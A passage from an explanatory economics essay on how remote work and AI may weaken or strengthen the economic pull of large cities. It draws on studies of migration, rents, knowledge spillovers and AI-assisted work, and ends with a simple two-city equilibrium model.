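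Most moves were out of expensive places. The share of people working from home rose by 21 percentage points in the San Francisco area and by 3 points in Bakersfield, a cheaper Californian city. Across metropolitan areas, each 10-point rise in remote work was associated with a 0.39-point fall in annual net migration. On that pattern, the share of workers San Francisco loses each year would be about 0.7 percentage points higher than Bakersfield's. The pattern is loose, though, and many places did not follow it.

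Bick and colleagues estimated the long-run effects with a model of 260 metropolitan areas, divided into five groups by pay. In the model, the eleven best-paid areas eventually lose 1.6 percent of their population, according to the paper's detailed results (its introduction gives 0.8 percent). The mix of residents changes much more. The number of people in those areas whose jobs could be done remotely falls by 17 percent, rents drop, and the number who have to commute rises by 9 percent as cheaper housing draws them in.

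Workers in the model do not all move to the cheapest town, because a remote worker who moves keeps her pay only while she has the job. If she loses it, she may not find another remote job and would then have to accept local wages. Distant employees seem to face a higher risk of job loss. Akan and colleagues found that when a firm shrank by 9 to 10 percent in a month, the share of distant staff who left was 1.9 percentage points higher than the share of nearby staff, and a similar gap remained after adjusting for age, sex and time in the job.

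### Rents and taxes

Li and Su (2025), in *The Great Reshuffle*, traced the effects on the places people left and the places they moved to. They tracked a 5 percent sample of Americans with credit records by billing address and estimated each person's income from their debts and other traits. People with above-average incomes led the movement to suburbs and smaller metropolitan areas, and it had not reversed by 2024. Lower-income people had largely returned to their old pattern of moves between metropolitan areas.

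Housing costs rose almost everywhere after 2020, but faster in the suburbs and less dense metropolitan areas. Li and Su estimate that when newcomers raised a neighbourhood's total income by 1 percent, its housing costs were 2.5 percent higher after two years and 1.8 percent higher after four. The effect was stronger where builders could not easily add homes. Since dense centres are usually the hardest places to build, the shift in demand away from them held down housing costs on average. Poorer households gained most because more of them live in those centres.

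In the data, the changes in rents were more than three times as large as the changes in population, and much larger than the rent changes in Bick and colleagues' model. People who work at home also want more space, so rents may have risen in some places without anyone moving there.

Tax revenue moved with the high earners. In Bick and colleagues' model, income tax revenue eventually falls by about 2 percent in the best-paid metropolitan areas and rises by up to 1 percent in the smallest. Akan and colleagues estimate that people who moved to lower-tax states while keeping their jobs reduced state income tax collections by $2.6 billion a year as of 2023. This estimate equals about 0.01 percent of national personal income and excludes people who changed employers when they moved. The loss falls heavily on a few states with high taxes on high earners.

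Some cities have offered these taxpayers cash to move. Tulsa, Oklahoma, offers remote workers $10,000. Bick and colleagues simulated a payment of about $4,000 and found that it brought in only 51 cents of tax for each dollar spent, because 97 percent of the money went to people who would have come anyway.

### Why some downtowns did not refill

Mobile phone records show that commuting trips in the largest American cities have stabilised at about 60 percent of their pre-pandemic level, while trips in smaller cities have fully recovered. Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg (2025) argue that large cities can get stuck at this lower level of commuting even after the pandemic has ended.

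The reason is that going to the office is worth more when other people go too. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute explains in its summary of the work that commuters gain from meeting their co-workers and people from other businesses in the city centre. If few others come in, a worker may as well stay home.

A simplified version shows how two outcomes can both last. Suppose going in is worth b × s to a worker, where s is the share of other workers who are there, and the journey costs her c. She goes if

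b × s > c

Suppose a day in the office is worth $50 to a worker if all her colleagues come in, and proportionally less if fewer do. Commuting costs her $30 a day, as it might in a large city. If 80 percent of her colleagues come in, the day is worth $40 and she goes. If a pandemic cuts that share to 30 percent, the day is worth $15 and she stays home. Her colleagues make the same calculation, so the office stays empty after the danger has passed. In a smaller city where commuting costs $10, a day worth $15 is still enough to bring her in, and the office fills up again.

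Remote work may leave everyone in a large city worse off, even when each person chooses sensibly. People who stay home save themselves the commute but ignore how much their presence benefited everyone else. Monte and colleagues estimate an average welfare loss of 2.3 percent in cities where commuting stays permanently low.

Bick and colleagues find a more positive result, an average gain worth 0.72 percent of consumption, with nearly all of it going to people who can work remotely. Much of the disagreement comes from what each model includes. Bick and colleagues leave out agglomeration economies, so in their model workers can leave San Francisco without making those who stay less productive. They also count only full-time remote work and long-distance moves. Their estimate is a reasonable guide to who moves and who saves on rent, but not to whether dispersal reduces what cities produce, which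 depends on how much people gain from being near one another.

By the same logic, a quiet downtown can recover if enough people return together, because their presence makes coming in worthwhile for others. AI companies have recently been refilling some of San Francisco's offices.

### What distance cost

There is less direct evidence on the value of being near colleagues than on where workers live. Some of the best comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), in which Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company. The company's main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams sat entirely in one building, and others were split between the two.

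While the offices were open, engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22 percent more written comments on their code than engineers on split teams. Most of the difference disappeared when the pandemic closed the offices and everyone was equally far apart, so it is unlikely that the one-building teams were just more talkative. Junior engineers had the most to gain from the extra feedback.

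Engineers produced less code when they sat with their teams, and the drop was largest for senior engineers, who spent time teaching. Engineers who sat together also got smaller pay rises at first and larger ones later. A company that measured only one quarter's output could therefore conclude that remote work was a success while its junior staff were learning less. The study provides some of the firm evidence for the learning mechanism that was missing when Puga called economists' understanding of it shallow, but it covers only feedback within teams at a single employer. It does not show that people learn from strangers at other companies, which is the kind of knowledge spillover that cities in particular are supposed to provide.

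In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu used 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century to compare teams whose members worked in one city with teams spread across several. They counted a work as a breakthrough if later authors tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Remote teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs, across fields, periods and team sizes.

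Lin, Frey and Wu also found that team members working far apart tended to share late, technical tasks such as analysing data, and were less likely to come up with the idea or design the research together. This fits the view that finished knowledge is easier to share over a distance than half-formed ideas. But scientists choose their collaborators, so a team may be remote because its project needs a specialist from elsewhere for a well-defined job. Such projects might produce fewer breakthroughs even if everyone worked in the same place.

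Wages provide a broader test, because the urban wage premium should shrink if remote work makes proximity less valuable. Li and Su report that an earlier paper by Liu and Su (2024) found that the premium did shrink in the four years after the pandemic began, especially for highly skilled workers. The decline appeared in advertised wages before it appeared in payroll records. Liu and Su think big cities lost part of their productivity advantage. A decline for graduates would be an important change, because they had kept their premium through the decades when other workers lost theirs.

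Another possible explanation is that employers can pay some big-city staff less because those staff can now live where rents are lower, even though their work is just as productive. The wage data alone don't show which effect is larger.

### Leaving a centre, a metropolitan area or a labour market

Whether the forecasters of 2020 were right depends on what counts as leaving a city. A couple who move from a Manhattan flat to a house in New Jersey have left the centre, and Manhattan's landlords and restaurants lose their business. But both partners can still work for New York firms and go in to meet colleagues. Most households in the donut study made this kind of move.

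When an engineer moves to Boise, Idaho, but keeps her San Francisco job, San Francisco loses her rent and spending, and California may lose her income tax. But her employer is still in San Francisco, and its managers still decide there whom to hire and promote. She leaves San Francisco's labour market only when she takes a job with a firm elsewhere or her employer moves.

Li and Su's job figures show that employers dispersed much less than their staff, although the prediction that the next Silicon Valley would be "nowhere" required both to disperse. Where migration raised a county's total income by 1 percent over four years, local services such as shops and restaurants followed their customers, and employment in them rose by about 1 percent. Employment in information, finance and professional services rose by only about 0.26 percent, as most of those jobs stayed where the firms already were.

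In the first two years, professional jobs grew at about the same rate in dense and sparse counties. By early 2024 they were growing slightly faster in the sparse ones, which could be the start of a slower dispersal of firms. But most employers of remote workers had stayed in their original premises, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *As Jobs Become More Portable, Many Workers Move*.

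## How could AI weaken the pull of cities?

Remote work led many people to move, but most employers stayed where they were. A technology would disperse employers too only if it reduced what they gain from being in a large city. Some economists expect AI to do this by making it easier to learn without experienced colleagues nearby, fill jobs from a small pool of workers, and do without specialised suppliers.

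### Learning with nobody at the other end

Goff (2026) argues most directly that AI could weaken the pull of cities by giving people another way to learn. Unlike the telephone, AI can answer a question without a person at the other end. If a young accountant in a small town can learn from a chatbot what she would have learned from colleagues and acquaintances in Chicago, she has less reason to pay Chicago rents, and firms have less reason to look in Chicago for workers like her.

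Economic theory supports the conclusion if AI can replace those acquaintances. The model in *A Spatial Knowledge Economy* (Davis and Dingel, 2019) reproduces the higher rewards for skill in larger cities, and in it the time-consuming exchange of ideas holds cities together. A cheap source of ideas available everywhere would presumably weaken that force. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) is not about AI, but it models a similar shift. There, as trade becomes easier, knowledge from other regions becomes more important for innovation than knowledge from nearby, and economic activity spreads out. The change can be gradual or sudden, depending on how much local knowledge matters.

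For evidence, Goff relies on *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of about 5,000 customer support agents at a large American software company that introduced an AI assistant. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34 percent more, while the most experienced gained very little. A later revision put the average gain at 15 percent and the gain for less skilled agents at 30 percent.

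After two months, new agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 chats an hour. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Some of the learning seems to have lasted, because when the software failed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no improvement during these outages. The outages were rare, however, and the estimates are rough. The novices had evidently learned from the company's best agents without meeting them, which is why Goff treats the assistant as a close equivalent of a knowledge spillover.

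The assistant in this study was built on GPT-3, and most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. Current systems can do far more, so the gain measured then is a poor guide to how much they would help. A company might also use a better system to replace its novices instead of training them.

The study's setting limits what it can show about cities. About 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, answering questions from American small businesses, so their employer already knew the work could be done far from its customers. The knowledge also stayed within one company instead of passing between firms.

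### Do people stop asking one another?

AI would cost cities meetings if people consulted it instead of their colleagues, and the first evidence suggests that some do.

Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have taken to colleagues. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. About half of those interviewed said they worked with their teams much as before. The respondents volunteered, were not anonymous and worked for the company selling the product, so their experience is probably an extreme case.

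According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), engineers on the Claude Code team have a rule that they ask Claude about a piece of code before they look for its author. Claude also handles much of the routine code review. In the study by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, engineers who sat near their teammates received more written comments on their code. If AI can provide comments of the same quality, one of the few measured benefits of sitting together will shrink.

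In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a broader group. They gave 248 knowledge workers short descriptions of work tasks, some done with AI and some without, and asked how likely they would be to seek a particular colleague's help. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to ask was 0.24 points lower on average when the task involved AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and only 0.12 points for looking up facts. The latter was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because people were already less inclined to ask colleagues such questions.

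The brainstorming result is surprising because Goff expects cities to keep an advantage in producing new ideas, citing Lin, Frey and Wu's finding that remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs. But people may stop discussing ideas with colleagues even if AI's ideas are not as good. Cities would then lose some useful conversations, with no offsetting gain elsewhere. However, the experiment measured intentions in imagined situations, and the average effect was modest. The effect also depends partly on how firms set up their tools, since people were about 0.3 points more willing to ask for help if they used AI in a workspace their colleagues could see.

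### Knowledge that nobody records

AI passes on recorded knowledge much more readily than knowledge that people keep in their heads. Customer support is unusually well suited to this because companies keep every chat and its outcome. The assistant even learned habits that nobody had written down as rules, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution, because the best agents' chats showed them. So AI can pass on skills that experts would struggle to explain, provided there are records of the experts using them.

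Much of what people learn from acquaintances in a city is never written down. An engineer might hear that a supplier is about to fail, or why a rival abandoned a product. AI does not have this information unless someone records it and gives the system access. Companies can give AI access to their own documents and messages, which would help their staff learn from one another at a distance, but they have good reason to keep those records from competitors. AI could therefore replace much of the in-person learning within firms, but little of the gossip between people at different firms.

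Even inside a firm, people still take some questions to colleagues. One employee Anthropic interviewed said that Claude had reduced their dependence on the team by 80 percent, but that the remaining 20 percent was crucial. The Claude Code team still wants a lawyer to judge legal risk, specialists to check sensitive security code, and designers to judge whether a product is any good. Its head, Fiona Fung, expects this list to change as models improve. But the value of being near other people need not fall as much as the number of questions people ask each other. If someone moves to San Francisco mainly for help with the hardest fifth of their questions, they will still have most of their reason to pay its rents when AI can answer the rest.

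AI might also erode the shared knowledge that people and AI systems draw on. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a model in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work through a problem learn about their own situation and add a little to general knowledge. Accurate AI advice lets them make better decisions today with less effort, but the community learns less. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets good personal advice.

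The model of Acemoglu and colleagues does not include cities, and its implications for them depend on where the shared knowledge is. A city could lose what made it worth moving to if the knowledge belongs to a local industry, such as its film-makers. If the knowledge belongs to a profession spread across the world, every place would lose together and nobody would have a new reason to move. In the support study, the best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, although the quality of their work fell slightly, which is a faint sign of the mechanism. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant itself got worse during the study period.

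### Filling jobs from a smaller pool

A firm in a small town often can't find the specialist it needs, and AI could help by allowing less specialised people to do the work. A paralegal might draft documents that used to require an attorney, for example. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, estimated how far this could go, using descriptions of 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations. They had an AI model rate the expertise each task requires, first without AI assistance and then with it, and converted the ratings into months of training. They also removed the tasks that AI could do almost entirely by itself, about a fifth of the total. This gave each occupation an old requirement, R, and a new one, R′. The change in the number of people who qualify is

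Growth in the qualified pool = F(R) − F(R′)

where F is the share of the workforce that falls short of a given requirement. Suppose 70 percent of workers fall short of a job's old requirement and 59 percent fall short of the new one. The pool has then grown from 30 to 41 percent of the workforce. That increase of 11 percentage points is the average across the occupations in the study.

The pool grows in New York too, so why would this help a small town more? Extra candidates matter most where there are few to begin with. Suppose that each candidate's fit for a job is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates then has an average fit of

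n / (n + 1)

If AI doubles the number of candidates, a town that had two now has four, and the expected fit of the best one rises from 0.67 to 0.80. In a city that goes from 200 candidates to 400, the expected fit was already above 0.99 and hardly changes. The city's advantage in matching therefore shrinks.

Workers could benefit too, since someone who falls out with the only suitable employer in town would have an easier time if she could change occupations without moving away. Hosseini and Lichtinger also model such changes of occupation, and in their model AI shortens the time it takes to retrain. The effects build up slowly, with about 80 percent of the long-run change in wage inequality arriving within nine years.

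These estimates show much less growth in the pool of people qualified for jobs that need rare skills. The pool for university teaching assistants grows by almost 30 percentage points, but the pool for aerospace engineers barely grows. One reason is that AI takes over the engineers' paperwork, which leaves them with more demanding tasks on average. Another is that very few people are close to qualifying, so lowering the requirement a little admits almost nobody. Growth in the pool falls steeply for roughly the most expert tenth of the distribution.

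The lawyer who understands both patents and battery chemistry is in that top group, and firms put up with city rents partly to find people like her. AI might therefore help a small town fill an ordinary accounting job long before it helps a battery company there find a patent lawyer. The figures are also uncertain because they rest on one AI model's estimates of what AI can do. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare occupations, not places. And a paralegal who knows enough to do an attorney's work may still lack a licence.

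AI could also weaken the advantage of a city's large pool of workers by making it matter less whom a firm hires. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied contracts on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the skills and experience in a freelancer's profile became less predictive of client demand, while price became more predictive. If any competent freelancer with AI can do the job, a client gains little from having many to choose from. But Upwork's clients mostly buy short, well-defined jobs, and a firm hiring a head of research may still care a great deal whom it gets.

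### Services without a local market

A small town may have a general solicitor but too few customers to support an expert in software licensing. AI doesn't depend on local customers, because its developer pays the fixed costs once and sells everywhere. A furniture maker in a town of 5,000 can use the same system as a competitor in London to draft a contract, design a catalogue or fix its website.

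Duranton and Puga's model of shared suppliers can illustrate how much AI could weaken the pull of cities by providing services that towns lack. In the model, output per worker rises with the number of specialised services raised to the power e. Suppose e is 0.1, and a city offers 200 services while a town offers 20. Firms in the city then produce about 26 percent more per worker (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26). If AI provides 100 of the services the town lacks, the town has 120 to the city's 200, and the city's advantage falls to about 5 percent. This is a best case for dispersal, because it assumes that every service is equally important and that AI performs each one as well as a local specialist would.

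Firms are replacing some suppliers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks firms that were paying online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT appeared, using spending records from Ramp, a company that handles card payments and bills for American businesses. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending going to those marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. *AI's First Substitution*, an article by one of Stevens's colleagues, gives blog posts, logos and code fixes as examples of the work that moved to AI.

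AI also appears to be far cheaper than freelancers. The firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The next-heaviest users spent 30 cents more, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two. Neither figure includes the cost of staff to set up and check the AI. The heaviest users had also spent an unusually large amount on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the drop might have happened without AI.

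A more basic problem is that two of the best pieces of evidence that AI can replace people come from work that already didn't require people to be near each other. The firms hired their freelancers online, as a furniture maker in a small town could have done, and the support agents in the Philippines worked far from the people they served. Evidence that firms were dropping local design agencies, or law firms they meet in person, would be much more relevant to cities.

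The law firm would be especially hard to replace, because lawyers provide more than knowledge. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* notes that clients of a regulated solicitor in England and Wales have professional oversight and an established way to complain, while someone who uses an AI legal tool directly may have neither. A small firm might let AI draft a routine lease but want a solicitor to take responsibility for a contract its survival depends on. Simply Business' *Small businesses are using AI*, based on a survey by an insurance seller, reports that many small firms use AI for images, bookkeeping or computer code but trust it less as the stakes rise.

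Firms also don't benefit equally from AI tools that all of them can buy. In the survey behind Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026), 76 percent of small businesses used AI, but only 14 percent had fully built it into their core operations. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) found a similar gap among nearly 700 British firms. Over half used AI in some form, mostly general tools such as ChatGPT, and about one in ten had a system tailored to its own work. If tailoring AI takes consultants and engineers, firms in large cities may have an easier time finding them. Those firms would then get more out of AI than firms in small towns, which would rely on cheap general tools.

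### A forecast for 2035

Goff predicts that by 2035 the exponent linking GDP per head to city size will be at least one percentage point lower than it was in 2025. A fall from 0.05 to 0.04, for example, would cut the advantage in GDP per head of a city with a hundred times another's population from about 26 percent to about 20 percent. A one-point fall would remove between a tenth and a fifth of the usual measured exponent in ten years.

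The change is also small compared with the uncertainty in measuring it. When Card and colleagues adjusted for workers' recorded traits, their estimate of the wage elasticity fell by more than 0.01. Goff therefore asks for the same method to be used in both years, so that any errors would mostly cancel out.

Goff's forecast is bolder than it sounds when he describes AI as speeding up an existing decline. That decline appears in the wage premium after correction for sorting. GDP per head is not corrected for sorting, and Goff cites research showing that the uncorrected wage premium in American metropolitan areas rose between 1984 and 2020. If high earners keep gathering in large cities, the exponent could hold steady even while AI reduces what those cities add to anyone's productivity.

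He lists three ways he could be wrong. AI might have no lasting effect on the economy by 2035, which he thinks is unlikely. He might be right about AI, but other forces could keep the exponent from falling. Or AI might concentrate economic activity, which would do the most damage to his argument. He also admits that the exponent could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and he leaves out the possibility that AI replaces human labour altogether.

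If the exponent has not changed by 2035, it could not alone distinguish the second failure, in which AI weakened cities while something else strengthened them, from the third, in which AI never weakened them at all. Comparing young workers' wages across industries, as Goff suggests economists do, would help to separate the two. Some forecasters already expect AI to concentrate activity. Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026) predicts that major cities will gain most, because they have the skilled workers and professional firms best placed to use AI.

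## How could AI strengthen the pull, and which effect would win?

Oxford Economics expects major cities to gain most from AI, particularly in the United States, Europe and the Asia Pacific region, because the people best placed to use it already work there. Industrial centres and rural areas would gain less because they have fewer of the necessary skills and fewer jobs that AI can help with. Second-tier cities would have to compete with larger ones for skilled workers and innovative firms.

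This argument is about who lives in cities, and it would hold even if being near other people were worth nothing. If AI makes every lawyer 10 percent more productive, London gains more than Lincoln because it has more lawyers per head. But a lawyer in Lincoln has no new reason to move, since her output has risen by 10 percent there too. AI strengthens the pull of cities only if it widens the gap between what the same person can earn in a city and elsewhere.

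The strongest case for concentration therefore also claims that skilled workers make one another more productive. AI would then raise the output of the skilled people already in cities and attract more of them. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) concludes that generative AI magnifies the returns to agglomeration, though it compares neighbourhoods within one city.

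### Why skilled workers earn more where they are plentiful

*Cognitive Hubs and Spatial Redistribution* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Schwartzman, 2026) builds a model around the second claim. It divides American workers into those in "cognitive non-routine" occupations, such as managers, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, and everyone else. "Skilled workers" here means the first group, although more than a third of them have no four-year degree.

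The puzzle is why skilled workers earn more where there are more of them. In data for 2011 to 2015, where the skilled share of employment was 10 percentage points higher, skilled workers earned about 4 percent more relative to other workers, after adjustments for education, experience and other recorded traits. After allowing for local prices, their pay was about 5 percent higher, while other workers' pay was less than 1 percent higher. This is the opposite of what would happen if skilled workers lived in Austin, for example, only because they liked it, since employers there could then choose among many applicants and pay less.

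Local industries explain only part of this. A city full of software firms will naturally employ many programmers, but employers in such cities spend even more of their payroll on skilled staff than their industries would predict. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues conclude that skilled workers raise one another's productivity. In a detailed 2020 version of the paper, they express this as

ln(T) = γ × [τ_R × ln(S/L) + τ_L × ln(L)] + other local advantages

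Here T is the productivity that skilled workers contribute to a local industry, S is the number of skilled workers in the city, and L is the city's total employment. The coefficient τ_R measures how much a larger skilled share raises productivity, and τ_L measures how much a larger workforce does. Both effects are scaled down by γ, the share of an industry's sales that comes from its own work rather than from purchased materials or services.

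The preferred estimates are 1.30 for τ_R and 0.35 for τ_L. These can't be compared with the city-size elasticity g, because they describe a component of productivity inside the model. (Pay in the same data rises with city size at 0.059 for skilled workers and 0.050 for others.) Two examples give a better sense of scale:

- Moving from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where 36 percent of workers are skilled, to Austin, where 42 percent are, raises a skilled worker's productivity by about 6 percent. It lowers other workers' productivity by about 3 percent.
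- Moving from Trenton, New Jersey, which has about 182,000 workers, to Rochester, New York, which has about 433,000, raises productivity by about 11 percent for both groups.

A city's mix of workers matters as well as its size. When a shop assistant moves to Austin, the city's programmers gain a little because the city is bigger, but in these estimates they lose more because the skilled share of its workers falls.

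The model's results also depend heavily on spillovers. When Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues set both spillover coefficients to zero, skilled workers earned relatively less in the cities where they were most plentiful, as ordinary supply and demand would suggest. Without spillovers, skilled workers in the model would also have become much less concentrated between 1980 and the 2010s than they did.

### How firm are the estimates?

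Skilled workers may have moved to cities that were already productive. To get around this, the economists used only the differences in today's workforces that could be predicted from each city's population in 1920, its share of Irish immigrants that year, and whether it had a land-grant college. The Irish share matters because Irish Catholics founded schools and colleges early.

These facts predict today's workforce only weakly, so the estimates are imprecise. The standard error on 1.30 is 0.38, so the plausible range is roughly 0.6 to 2. A method that takes its predictions from the model itself gives 0.75, according to the supplemental appendix of Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues. Both estimates are positive, but the spillover could be little more than half the headline figure.

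Sorting is a more serious problem. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues adjust pay for recorded traits but don't follow people from job to job. They argue that if unrecorded talent explained the pattern, talented people in other occupations would also move to skilled cities in large numbers, and pay in those occupations shows no sign of this. But Card and colleagues, who did follow people, traced most of graduates' additional pay advantage in large places to sorting. The two studies group workers and cities differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, Card and colleagues' payroll evidence suggests that some of what the model counts as spillovers is talent that people brought with them.

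### Adding AI to the model

Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues don't model AI, so we have to infer its effect. Suppose AI makes an hour of skilled work 10 percent more productive everywhere. Before wages adjust, the labour cost of each unit of output falls by about 6 percent in a city where skilled staff receive 60 percent of the payroll, and by about 4 percent in a city where they receive 40 percent.

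Firms in the first city can now undercut their rivals. They expand, offer higher pay and attract skilled workers from elsewhere. If skilled workers' share of the city's workforce rises, they all become more productive, which lowers costs again. The process stops when rents have risen far enough, or when the only skilled workers left to attract would much rather live somewhere else.

But firms in the second city also have a reason to use more skilled workers, and because they started with fewer, their demand rises by a larger percentage. The first city probably still keeps an advantage because the model assumes that customers switch easily between suppliers, so a 1 percent cost advantage raises a city's sales relative to a rival's by about 10 percent. Estimates in other research range from 3 to 17 percent, and near the bottom of that range the first city would lose most of its lead.

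The same model can represent Goff's argument that AI will replace learning from other people. If AI does, τ_R and τ_L fall, and in the extreme case skilled workers become cheapest where they are most plentiful. So the disagreement is partly about which changes more, the productivity of skilled workers or the benefit they get from one another.

Which effect wins also depends on who gains most from AI. The case for concentration assumes that skilled workers do, but in the customer support study novices gained most and the best agents gained very little. If AI had that effect in law and engineering, it would help places that lack experts to catch up. Support work is a poor guide to those professions, though, because the assistant suggested answers that the best agents already knew. AI that carries out whole projects could favour people who know which projects are worth doing and can tell when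 the results are wrong.

### When human attention is the bottleneck

Anthropic's study of its own workforce gives an early picture of such work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the AI agents employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person also rose, with engineers submitting five times as many code changes as six months earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*.

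Agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. People also couldn't read everything the agents wrote. An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read a week's output at normal speed (Hochstein 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*), but a week has only 168 hours. In finance and accounting, reading a week's output would take 43 hours, slightly more than a normal working week.

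When AI agents are plentiful and human attention is scarce, people who choose the right task or quickly spot a bad result become more valuable. Anthropic's hiring managers now give more weight to judgment and the ability to work independently, and less to technical expertise. If people with good judgment are concentrated in large cities, this shift supports the first part of the case for concentration.

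The second part requires that such people gain from being near one another. The best evidence for this is that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from the company's growth and from hiring for nontechnical roles, but technical staff who don't manage anyone still spent 16 percent more time in meetings. According to Hochstein, the study suggests that this is because engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion.

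Anthropic's staff take many questions to Claude that they once took to colleagues, so each piece of work probably needs less conversation. But they complete far more work, and they now spend more time talking overall. This is much like Gaspar and Glaeser's argument about the telephone. Cities could benefit in the same way if more projects lead to more decisions that people prefer to make together.

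But meetings inside one company are weak evidence that AI strengthens the pull of cities. Hochstein describes the meetings as face-to-face, but calendar records may not distinguish a shared room from a video call, and colleagues could meet just as easily in an office park outside a small town. In the same study, employees discourage private work in direct messages and unrecorded meetings because it is "invisible" and "confusing" in a workplace that relies on AI. This is evidence for dispersal, because if firms write down more of what their staff know so that agents can use it, people in other cities can use it too.

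Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because it can afford enormous amounts of computing and its staff are under pressure to use Claude for everything. Agents may need less supervision as they improve, and human attention would then stop being the bottleneck.

### Fewer junior hires

The same study found a change that could weaken cities. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and their share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Junior engineers mostly carry out well-defined tasks, which AI agents now do. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻.

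Anthropic roughly tripled in size over the year, so these falling shares don't mean it employs fewer juniors. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors among them roughly doubled. But a company whose junior share fell by the same proportion without any growth in staff would have a third fewer juniors.

Junior workers have some of the strongest reasons to be in a large city, because they have the most to learn from colleagues nearby and the experience raises their later pay. If city firms offer fewer first jobs, fewer graduates will move there to learn, and some who would have become senior staff will never gain the experience. Hochstein argues that, for software engineers in general, an industry that stops hiring juniors eventually runs out of seniors.

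This would take years to show up in city populations. At first, a city that loses junior jobs while its experienced workers become more productive could have higher average pay and output per worker. Its pull would then look stronger even though fewer young people were moving there.

### Smaller firms and attractive places

The economist Tyler Cowen made a different argument for concentration in 2023. He expects AI to make firms smaller, which would give people more choice about where to live and so favour attractive places. A firm of 500 people has to be somewhere with plenty of accountants, engineers and salespeople to hire, but if five people with AI can do the same work, they can settle wherever they like.

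Whether that helps large cities depends on what the founders find attractive. Some will want the restaurants, museums and potential partners of New York, and others will want a house near a ski slope. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues estimate that larger cities appeal more to skilled workers than to others, which suggests that many founders would choose a large city.

Evidence from remote work suggests the opposite. Workers who could keep a big-city salary while living anywhere tended to leave the most expensive metropolitan areas. Founders may stay if they still need investors and customers nearby, but then they are not entirely free to choose where to live. Cowen's argument therefore applies best to attractive places where housing is not too expensive, many of which are medium-sized.

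### A two-city calculation

A small model can show how the opposing effects combine. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. There are two cities, Big and Small, and identical workers who can move freely between them. Pay in each city follows the same equation as output per worker did earlier, A × N^g, where N is population, g is the city-size elasticity and A is everything else. Living costs, including time lost to commuting and crowding, rise with population too:

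Living costs = N^d

In spatial equilibrium, pay divided by living costs is the same in both cities. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

ln(N_Big / N_Small) = ln(A_Big / A_Small) / (d − g)

The numerator is the part of the productivity gap between the cities that doesn't come from their size. The denominator is how much faster living costs rise with population than pay does. It has to be positive, because otherwise each newcomer would make Big more attractive and everyone would end up there.

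Suppose d is 0.08, g is 0.05, and Big has four times as many people as Small. The productivity gap must then be 0.0416 in logarithms, or a little over 4 percent. AI could reduce g by making it less useful to have many people nearby, as Goff expects. Or it could widen the productivity gap by favouring the industries and skills that Big already has.

| Case | g | Productivity gap (log) | Size ratio | Big's share of people (%) |
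|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.0416 | 4.00 | 80 |
| AI reduces the value of nearness | 0.04 | 0.0416 | 2.83 | 74 |
| AI favours Big's industries | 0.05 | 0.0516 | 5.58 | 85 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.0516 | 3.63 | 78 |

In the last case AI raises Big's productivity advantage by about one percent and Big still shrinks, because the drop in g matters more. Big keeps its original size only if

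Increase in productivity gap = fall in g × ln(size ratio)

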